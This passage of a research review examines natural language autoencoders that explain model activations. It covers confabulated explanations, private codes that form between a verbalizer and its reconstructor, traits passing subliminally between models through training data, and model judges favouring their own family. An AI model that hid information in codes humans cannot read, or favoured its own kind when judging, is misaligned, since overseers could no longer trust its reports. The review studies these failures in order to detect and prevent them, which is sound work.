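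Wording seems to matter a little. About 5% of the rewrites caused a loss of more than 25%, and a person can't tell from the text which ones they are. Rewrites by the outside model also caused slightly larger losses than word changes of the same size that the verbalizer might have produced (p = 0.04). The outside model and the verbalizer both came from Qwen2.5-7B, so the test could have missed conventions that both learned from their shared training.

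### Explanations that are useful and mostly false

The explanations still work when reworded, but many of their claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text against the text itself. General claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading the explanations for their themes and not relying on single claims.

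In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how useful and how false the explanations from four released NLAs were. They gave the explanations to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had not trained with either the explainer or the reader. From the explanation alone, it chose the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. It also answered questions about matters such as topic, sentiment and tense with 79 to 86% accuracy. But a judge that compared the explanations with the source text found 76 to 93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted.

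One of their examples shows how both can be true. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation instead gives the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but any reader of English can tell from them that the source text is giving somebody's real name. A false claim can therefore help a reader through what it ordinarily suggests, without any private code.

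The 76 to 93% figure may also exaggerate how wrong the explanations are about the activation. Lek and colleagues' judge saw only the text up to the activation, so a correct claim about what the target model expected next could count as unsupported, though the invented names would still be errors.

In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. It might have been expected to fall, because when they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the pattern was noisy. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The results may differ because the models and judges differed, but neither is a reason to expect more truthful text from a better reconstruction score.

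At the same time, the explanations in Lek and colleagues' runs became more specific. The researchers tested this by swapping the explanation of one text, such as "Alice lent Bob a book", for the explanation of a very similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the separate model was typically 1.8 to 3 times as likely to answer correctly with the right explanation as with the swapped one. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio had risen to between 3.3 and 11.

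An experiment cited by Lek and colleagues shows that explanations need little truth to get a good reconstruction score. It used Anthropic's training code on Qwen2.5-7B and varied only the descriptions Claude wrote for the warm start, which were ordinary for one explainer-reader pair and deliberately false for another.

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
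|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second pair reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training did remove useless text in another run, where every description in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer dropped that sentence within 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information, but a false claim may survive because it can still be informative if it varies with the input.

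This could mean that the second pair had developed a code, in which particular falsehoods stood for particular kinds of text. A simpler possibility is that a few true words may explain most of the result. Even when Claude was inventing the rest, it nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. A pair that started only from the last paragraph of each description, which deals with that word, reached 67%. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and its results don't show which explanation is right.

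### How much the specific claims matter

Dingeto tested directly whether the reconstructor relies on specific claims. He took 1,517 claims from the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and had another model change one at a time to a false alternative. His score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect reconstruction, and the unaltered explanations scored 0.84. He counted a claim as mattering if changing it lowered the score by more than 0.05, and only 2.1% of the claims did. The figure was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

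The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The editing also has to be precise. The first editing model Dingeto tried changed more than the intended claim in about a third of cases, which made about seven times as many claims appear to matter.

He also fitted probes, which are small linear models that predict a particular fact directly from an activation. They recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. Much of the detail was apparently not in the activations for the verbalizer to report, or at least not in a form that a probe or reconstructor could use. The released NLA seems to get its high score mainly from the gist of the text.

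Denamganaï reached a similar result by using the explanations in a reference game. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from the verbalizer's account of a conversation and from other accounts, and the account whose rebuilt activation lay closest to the original won. The verbalizer's account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations. Denamganaï then had a model change a single claim in the verbalizer's account, such as "trademark" to "copyright" in an account of a question about compliance. The original account beat these altered versions only 60% of the time (95% interval 47 to 73%), where guessing would give 50%.

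The geometry explains why one false word costs so little. The rebuilt activation is already about 22 degrees away from the true one. Changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating these small angles as distances on a flat surface gives

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

so the error grows by about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average that Denamganaï measured for the false versions. Substituting an account of another conversation adds almost 24 degrees. A light paraphrase adds 1.78 degrees on average, so the reconstructor penalises a true account in new words far more than a false account in the old ones.

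The 60% calls for caution because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original account is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in the released Qwen2.5-7B explanations lacked support in the source, so some of the edits probably replaced one falsehood with another. In those cases, even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. The small angles don't depend on this assumption, and they show that the reconstructor's output barely changes when a single claim changes.

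### A code made of false statements

In real text, it is hard to know exactly what an activation contains, so Dingeto also built a synthetic setting. He trained a small model on 120,000 stories that all followed the same template, with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took the model's activation after it had read the name, place and object but not the activity or ending, so the activation could not contain those last two. He then trained a small verbalizer and reconstructor in the usual way.

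In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's explanation placed her at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94.

| Detail | In the story | In the explanation | Fall in score when Dingeto changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity, not yet read | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending, not yet read | bead | shell | 0.00 |

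The reconstructor relied on three false details and hardly used the one true one. The activity is the strangest of the false details, because the target model had not yet reached that part of the story. The verbalizer had to name some activity and nothing constrained its choice, so the word it chose could carry information about something else.

All five of Dingeto's standard runs developed codes like this, three with stories and two with a marketplace template. To test whether the codes were private, he replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's explanations. The original reconstructor had relied on the coded details in 53 to 89% of cases, depending on the run and the detail. The independent one relied on them in 8 to 23% of cases, though it still used the true claims. Another independent reader, trained on different sentence patterns, gave nearly the same results.

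Missing information in the activation doesn't fully explain the codes. In the marketplace runs, a probe read some details correctly from the activation 55 to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time. The verbalizer could have stated these details correctly more often, but training didn't reward it for doing so.

A paraphrase test could easily miss such a code. It catches codes that depend on particular words, but a code can also depend on what a sentence claims, which a careful paraphrase preserves. If somebody rewrites "at the market" as "in the marketplace", the false claim remains, and a reconstructor that treats the two phrases as equivalent can still use it.

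| Test | Code in word choice | Code in false claims | Reliance on gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the explanation | Score falls | Score may hold up | Score holds up |
| Change one specific claim | Depends on which words change | Score falls | Score barely moves |
| Use an independent reader | Score falls | Score falls | Score mostly holds up |

The results for the released Qwen2.5-7B pair fit the last column best. The score holds up when the text is paraphrased, few claims affect it individually, and a separate model can get a good deal of information from the text. The independent-reader test is the least complete, because Lek and colleagues' separate model answered questions instead of rebuilding activations. Dingeto swapped reconstructors in the synthetic setting but not for the released pair. A test that changes one claim at a time could also miss a code spread thinly over many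 claims.

The synthetic setting was probably unusually favourable to codes. Every explanation had to fill the same five slots from short lists of words, including slots about events that had not happened yet. The released verbalizer can write a few hundred words on any subject, so it can convey the gist without a code. Dingeto's experiment shows that ordinary training can produce private codes and that a good reconstruction score won't reveal them, but it doesn't show how common they are in large models.

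### Changing what training rewards

One response is to reward the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto tried this in two ways on the released pair. Both raised the measure used in training, but his separate check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had apparently learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the measure. Rewarding reliance alone could also encourage coded claims, since the reconstructor relies on those too.

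Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task instead. An ordinary reconstructor has to give one answer, so it aims for the average of all the activations that fit the text. For activations of length 1, the smallest possible loss is

2 − 2 × (length of that average)

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, just like the average of all four, so the explanation leaves the loss at 2. In Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the explanation now helps by ruling out north.

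On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects. As Lek and colleagues acknowledge, it still rewards any text that helps predict the activation, so it does not directly reward truth.

Dingeto's own remedy leaves the verbalizer and reconstructor alone and trains the target model. The method, which he calls RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the target model's layers. During training, they have to read chosen facts from its activations:

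total loss = language-model loss + w × predictor loss

The weight w sets how much these facts count. The predictors get their answers from the text, not from an explanation, so no message passes between two models in which a code could form. To make sure that the target model and the predictors have not just adapted to each other, Dingeto fits new probes afterwards and reports only what those probes can decode.

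In the synthetic setting, this worked almost perfectly. New probes could read every chosen fact, and the target model's predictions were almost as good as before. When new verbalizers and reconstructors were trained on the target model's activations, the verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and no private code developed in any of five runs. In the story about Mia, the new verbalizer correctly named the forest and the compass, and the reconstructor used both. The verbalizer still guessed an ending that the activation could not contain, and got it wrong, but the reconstructor did not use that detail.

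The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model so that probes could tell which of them had appeared recently. When a new verbalizer named one of these words, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a verbalizer on an ordinary version of the model. It also mentioned 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7%. Codes may have persisted, since the reconstructor still relied on many more words than were true.

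The probes did better than the verbalizer at this scale. At the same coverage as the verbalizer, a probe was right about 80% of the time. Several changes to the verbalizer and reconstructor, including a larger model and a direct reward for truth, did not close the gap. For facts chosen in advance, consulting the probe would therefore be more reliable than reading the explanation.

RECAP also has to be part of the target model's training. Most of its benefit was gone after 250 further training steps without the predictors, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP also makes the model less certain about the next token, and this effect grows with the number of facts. The increase in uncertainty was about 1% for 64 words, which was indistinguishable from zero, and about 15 to 22% for 512 words.

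RECAP's more basic limit is that someone has to choose the facts beforehand. It doesn't protect anything else, but much of an NLA's appeal is that it can bring up something nobody thought to ask about. RECAP also makes a fact readable without showing that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

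Even an explanation with no code and no invented details could be wrong about what the model is doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction only requires the text to pick out the right activation. Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation as a response to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model has decided to soften some bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs. If the second part is false but leads to nearly the same rebuilt activation as a true statement would, the explanation will score just as well.

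Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test doesn't settle this. True claims helped the reconstructor more than false ones, but all the claims were about the input text, and none described what the model was planning or why. Related false claims also helped more than unrelated ones. The paper argues that this is to be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject. True claims would then help most because they are usually the closest.

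One objection is that editing an explanation can change the model's behaviour in the expected direction. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and altered the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice. The paper accepts that, but points out that the activation might encode a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers. The edit would probably have a similar effect in each case.

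The same kind of edit can still provide a test, because the target model determines the result, not the reconstructor. The paper suggests changing only the part of an explanation that says what the activation does. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score does not support that part. If it changes, researchers can add the difference to the target model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. In the apologetic-words example, removing the supposed decision to soften bad news should make the model break the news more bluntly.

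## Do similar models understand each other's explanations better than people do?

Most models that read explanations never trained alongside the explainer, but they may belong to its family, meaning that one developer built both on a similar design and probably with much of the same data. An explanation could help the explainer's family more than other models, and it could also help models in general more than people. Suppose it raises a same-family reader's score by 30 points, another company's model's by 29 and a person's by 5. Comparing only the two models would show almost no insider advantage, even though the explanation helps the person much less than either model.

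### Similar models write better explanations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can explain it. The main model they sought to explain was Llama-3.1-8B. They trained several explainer models on existing descriptions of its features, inserting each feature's direction where the numbers for a word would normally go. They then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations.

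| Explainer | Resemblance to the target | Match with existing feature labels (out of 100) | Simulation score for whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Same model | 76 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 77 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 77 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 74 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70 | 0.21 |

Resemblance here is the correlation between the two models' responses along the target's feature directions when both read the same text. The models most closely related to the target explained it about as well as it explained itself, and a Llama model almost nine times the target's size did worse. On whole activations, Qwen scored well below the 0.39 achieved by a method that copied the description of the most similar training feature.

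These results concern writing explanations, not reading them. Two models can both represent sailing but use unrelated directions for it, so a resemblance of 0.1% doesn't mean that Qwen lacks Llama's concepts. The format of the numbers matters a lot for the 70B model, which needed an extra layer to convert the target's activations into its own format. The explainer scored 0.13 on whole activations when that layer started from random values, and the 0.34 in the table when Li and colleagues first trained the layer to line up the two models' activations. Someone reading the finished explanation sees only words, so they don't face this difficulty.

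Another of their tasks used no activations. The explainers saw a multiple-choice question with a hint and had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows the percentage of predictions the explainers got exactly right after training on the task.

| Model making the prediction | Llama-3.1-8B's answers | Qwen3-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 83 |

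Each model predicted its own answers better than the other did. The models had no explanations to read, so this advantage belongs in the no-explanation baseline. A simulator from the target's family may therefore have an advantage before it reads any explanation.

### A word that shortens answers

In a Google DeepMind paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, until Gemma replied in a single sentence when a prompt used the word to describe the requested answer. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, and oddly, one of its suggestions was "lack".

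When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the made-up word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call words like "lack" "machine-only synonyms" because they affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect.

They measure the strength of a word by how far it moves the model toward the training examples:

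share of the gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%, of the gap in Gemma.

The later tests count against the possibility that any odd request would shorten the answers, since asking for a "record" answer had no effect and asking for a "statement" answer closed 86% of the gap. But the "lack" experiment was informal, and both models came from the same developer. The researchers also didn't ask people what "a lack answer" might be, and some would probably guess that it leaves things out.

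Many of the other odd synonyms may be left over from the words that training started with. The numbers representing a made-up word have to start as those of an existing word, and the word for short answers started as "accurate". Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Another made-up word that made Gemma overuse "like" started as "single". Its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone", and none of those listed closed more than 5% of the gap. But "identical" closed 57% of the gap for short answers, which is hard to explain by its ordinary meaning.

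### Traits that pass between models in training

Subliminal learning is often the first example people give of models exchanging messages that humans cannot see. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025: a student model picks up a teacher's favourite animal from sequences of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student may do more than name the animal. If the teacher prefers cats, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

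Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between models with different initial weights, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. A simplified version goes as follows. The student has weights θ. The teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the fondness for cats. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly. On any given text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If training reduces the squared difference between them, one step moves the student's weights by

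step = η JᵀJδ

where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The part of this step that points toward the teacher has the sign of

δ · step = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

So, to a first approximation, copying the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher, even when the text has nothing to do with cats. The argument fails if the two models started from unrelated weights, because δ is then no longer a small change.

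In practice, some of the effect survives between unrelated models, as Tang and colleagues found, but it is usually much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports on two students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the setting. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting was run only once, but smaller repeats showed the same gap.

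*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and that adding this direction also slightly changes how the model continues unrelated text. The direction helped predict that model's text more reliably than another model's.

The signal is sometimes easier to detect than the name suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. A person could find the unusually common numbers by counting, but couldn't work out from the counts which animal the teacher liked.

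All of this happens through training, so the argument above doesn't apply to a simulator that only reads an explanation, because its weights don't change. Some readers train on explanations, including Choi and colleagues' simulator and the reconstructor in an NLA. Subliminal learning is more relevant to them, though the experiments with number sequences didn't test whether it would improve their scores.

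### Shared mistakes

Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

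Part of this agreement may have nothing to do with how developers make models, since tempting options and mistakes in the answer key affect any capable reader. A group of people taking the same test would also agree on more than a third of their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites one comparison with people, in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

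*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose their numbers independently of each other and of the facts. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, the correlation between their errors is

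0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

Two people guessing at random could therefore produce a higher correlation than the three models did. The models' forecasts may be alike, but this figure doesn't show it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

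If two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly, by chance they would both be right on 25% and pick the same wrong option on 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 8.3%, so they would agree on 33.3%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.40.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. After controlling for the judged models' actual accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65.

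Shared mistakes are probably the reason, as with the graders in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Goel and colleagues also found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. If that continues, using a simulator from another company will protect less against shared mistakes than it used to.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Model judges also favour familiar authors when there is no single right answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

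own-answer bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own author

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the author ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about a tenth of a place, so the effect does not depend on recognising a name.

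This could be a preference for a model's own text or for its family's style. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having no model judge its own answers. Judges still gave their family's answers 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answers people preferred.

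To measure a judge's bias toward its own model family, it is important to compare different judges on the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did. By this method, the Qwen and Yi judges both had a bias of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families instead gives the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none, mostly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak.

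Familiar wording seems to be a large part of why judges prefer text from their own model family. Each token of that text was about twice as predictable to them as a token of other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the same-family effect fell by 61%. A statistical adjustment like this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Not every judge favours its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found that judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were modestly lenient toward their own families.

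Ren and colleagues' listeners felt more confident about languages close to their own, even when they understood them no better. A model that rates explanations could likewise prefer those from similar models without understanding them better. Simulation scoring gives some protection because it checks the simulator's predictions against what the target does. If researchers only ask a model which explanation looks best, explanations from its own model family will probably have an unfair advantage.

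### The same explanations, read by people

The most direct way to compare people and models as readers is to give both the same explanations and the same task. Researchers often use counterfactual simulatability, which tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict the target model's answer to a changed question. Suppose the target model says that a 20-tonne lorry may cross a bridge because the limit is 25 tonnes. A reader who believes the explanation should predict that the model will say "no" for a 30-tonne lorry. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this test to language models' explanations of their own answers in 2023.

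The clearest comparison with people is still a small study by Hong and Roth. Its 28 human participants gained only 2 points from the explanations, or 5% of the gap to a perfect score, while both model readers gained far more. We would expect this pattern if explanations contain something that only models can use.

But there are more ordinary possible reasons. People get tired and skim, especially when they have to predict a chatbot's answers to dozens of questions. The models' gains may also have been smaller on the subset of items that people saw. And the human result is imprecise. If each participant had made 20 predictions with explanations and 20 without, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so the true gain could be zero or several times the observed 2 points.

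*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used only model readers, but it shows how much of an explanation is specific to the model that wrote it. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models reasoned step by step about questions on a passage, and GPT-5-mini then used the reasoning to predict the same model's answers or another model's. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of the benefit came from information that wasn't specific to Llama, such as the content of the passage.

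Some of that benefit may come from leaked answers. In both examples the paper prints, the reasoning discusses the very question whose answer GPT-5-mini has to predict. A reader can use such reasoning to predict well without learning anything about how the target works.

As a check, Hong and Roth gave Llama's explanations to a second reader, DeepSeek-R1. It gained 17.9 points from the step-by-step reasoning, which again helped more than any other kind of explanation. So a reader from another company can use these explanations. But neither reader was a Llama model, so the paper does not show whether a Llama reader would have gained more. It also does not show how closely model readers match people.

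Other studies compare people and models as judges of quality. In Li and colleagues' study, one person and GPT-4.1-mini both compared 100 pairs of feature descriptions, each with the label it was supposed to match. They gave the same verdict on 64 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 3. On the other 33, one of them saw a tie. The reported agreement of 81% gives partial credit for near misses. In Awuni and colleagues' study of ordinary answers, two trained people agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. Where they agreed, the panel of models matched them 57.1% of the time, and always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42.1% of the time.

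These figures show that people and models often like the same texts, but not that both can use them. In Boyce and colleagues' tangram study, the correlation between a model's success and people's on individual descriptions was only 0.33.

The evidence is thinnest where the questions about families and people meet:

| Work | Who wrote the text | Which models read or judged it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
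| Li and colleagues | Relatives of the target and others | One simulator and one judge | One person checked the judge |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Gemma and Gemini | Gemma and Gemini | Nothing |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Three families | Two models from outside those families | Nothing |
| Awuni and colleagues | Four families | The same four families | Rated answers |

Awuni and colleagues have the right design for comparing model families, but their judges rated answers and didn't use explanations. Hong and Roth's earlier study had people use the explanations, but it compared a weaker model with a stronger one, so differences in ability could hide an effect of family. None of these experiments both tests every combination of explainer and reader families and has people do the same task.

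### Why ordinary meaning may dominate

Models learn language mostly from text that people wrote, so any two models are most likely to share a word's common meaning. Pairs in a reference game develop new meanings together, but an explainer that hasn't trained with its reader has had no chance to do so. An unusual meaning would work between them only if both had learned it separately, which can happen, as "lack" suggests.

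Hewitt and colleagues' own results support this. Besides asking Gemma for synonyms, they asked it twelve open questions about each made-up word and used Gemini to turn the answers into plain-English instructions. They then gave Gemma these instructions instead of the made-up word.

| What replaced the made-up word | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the made-up word itself) | 92% |
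| Plain-English instructions | 83% |
| The best synonym | 39% |
| The first synonym | 25% |

The instructions for producing wrong answers, for instance, told the model to reply with random words, cut answers short and make spelling mistakes. A person could follow them without special knowledge of Gemma. Instructions worked less well for the word that made Gemma overuse "like", closing only 32% of the gap.

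Evidence from unrelated readers points to the same conclusion. DeepSeek could use Llama's reasoning, and in Lek and colleagues' experiments another DeepSeek model got useful information from NLA explanations, though it had not been trained with either model in the pair. Tests with these readers cannot rule out a habit that all language models share and people lack, because the readers would have it too.

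Some evidence suggests that ordinary-looking text can affect models in ways that people miss. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues in which a hidden preference passed between model families through natural language. Another study found that natural language carries such influence to a different model more readily than numbers do. As with the number sequences, though, the student models had to train on the text, and the text wasn't meant to explain anything.

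People may also gain less than models from an explanation because a model can read a long technical text in seconds and usually knows the jargon. If a person fails because she doesn't know what an activation is, a definition will help her, and the explanation may then serve her as well as it serves the model. A definition wouldn't help her with a hidden meaning, since no dictionary entry for "lack" would tell her to expect a shorter recipe for tiramisu.

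## How can explanations be tested and trained for readers outside the pair?

An outsider may gain less from an explanation than an insider does because the explanation contains something only the explainer and insider share, or because the outsider is a worse reader. Researchers can tell these causes apart by adding a second explainer that has its own usual reader.

### Two explainers and two readers

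Call the explainers A and B, and their usual readers a and b. Both explainers describe the same target model, and both readers answer the same questions with each set of explanations. That gives four scores, and

private part = [S(A, a) − S(A, b)] − [S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

The first bracket is reader a's lead over b with A's explanations, and the second is a's lead with B's. If a is merely the better reader, it should lead by the same amount both times. Here are two invented cases:

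| Case | Explainer | Reader a | Reader b | Lead of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 2 | A | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| 2 | B | 60 | 65 | −5 |

The private part is 15 − 15 = 0 in case 1 and 30 − (−5) = 35 in case 2. In case 1, a researcher who tested only A's explanations would have found an insider advantage of 15 points, but reader a is also 15 points ahead with explanations that B wrote for b.

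Those 35 points are the combined effect of shared background in both pairs. If it helps both insiders equally, each gains 17.5 points from it, and the other 12.5 points of a's lead with A's explanations come from skill. But one pair could also account for all 35, and we can't tell from the four scores how the points are divided.

The readers' no-explanation baselines cancel out of the formula, but they are still worth measuring because they can show whether a reader had room to improve. Suppose reader a hardly needs help and scores 96 with A's explanations and 97 with B's, while reader b scores 60 with A's and 80 with B's. The formula gives (96 − 60) − (97 − 80) = 19, but B may just be the clearer writer, and a may have had no room to benefit.

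The design also misses any convention that A and B share. If both explainers write "lack" to mean "short" and both readers take it that way, all four scores rise and the private part stays at zero, even though the explanations would confuse a person. Finding such a convention requires one of the pairs to be human.

### What the simpler checks find

Most researchers will have only one explainer, and several cheaper checks cover part of the same ground.

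| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Clues in the test and the reader's own knowledge | Why an explanation helps |
| Shuffled explanations | Scores that come from length or style | Private conventions, because shuffling removes them along with the ordinary meaning |
| Paraphrase | A code in the choice of words | A code in false claims |
| Changing one claim | Claims the reader relies on | A code spread thinly over many claims |
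| Independently trained reader | Conventions from joint training | Habits that both readers got from similar data |
| Reader from another model family | Habits of one family | Habits of language models in general |
| People new to the explainer | Anything that people can't use | Whether the cause is a private convention or ordinary difficulty |

Changing single claims and also swapping in an independent reader can partly substitute for testing a second pair. Dingeto did both, and the true claims served as a control for reading skill. The pair's own reader outscored the independent one by 0.17 to 0.38 in his ordinary synthetic runs, and by about 0.003 after he trained the target model to keep the facts readable.

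Changing the reader's model family may matter little when the goal is to rank writers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ranked 12 larger models by how often small models reached the right answer after reading the first part of a larger model's reasoning. Two small readers from different companies produced nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.90), and readers from the writers' own families also broadly agreed. A ranking can still hide a family advantage, because a few extra points for every Qwen model may not move any of them past a competitor. The study had no human readers.

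### A panel of strangers

The experiments in which strangers read other people's tangram descriptions are a good template for a human panel. Boyce and colleagues compared descriptions from the first and last rounds of a game. For an AI explainer, researchers could save explanations from early and late in its training. For each explanation, people and the model reader would both choose which of the same 12 passages it describes. If the model reader's score rises over training while people's scores fall, the explainer and the model reader are probably developing a code. If both rise, the explanations are probably getting better.

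*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) describes an online tangram game with two features worth copying. Players had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and the pictures changed places on every trial so that players couldn't use position as a clue. Players also learned after each choice whether they were right. Panel members should probably not get this feedback, since it teaches people the explainer's habits.

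How many answers would such a panel need? The tangram game gives a rough starting point. According to *TRACE* (2026), people who chose after the describer's first message were right 77% of the time in the first round. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers for each kind of explanation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.10² ≈ 313

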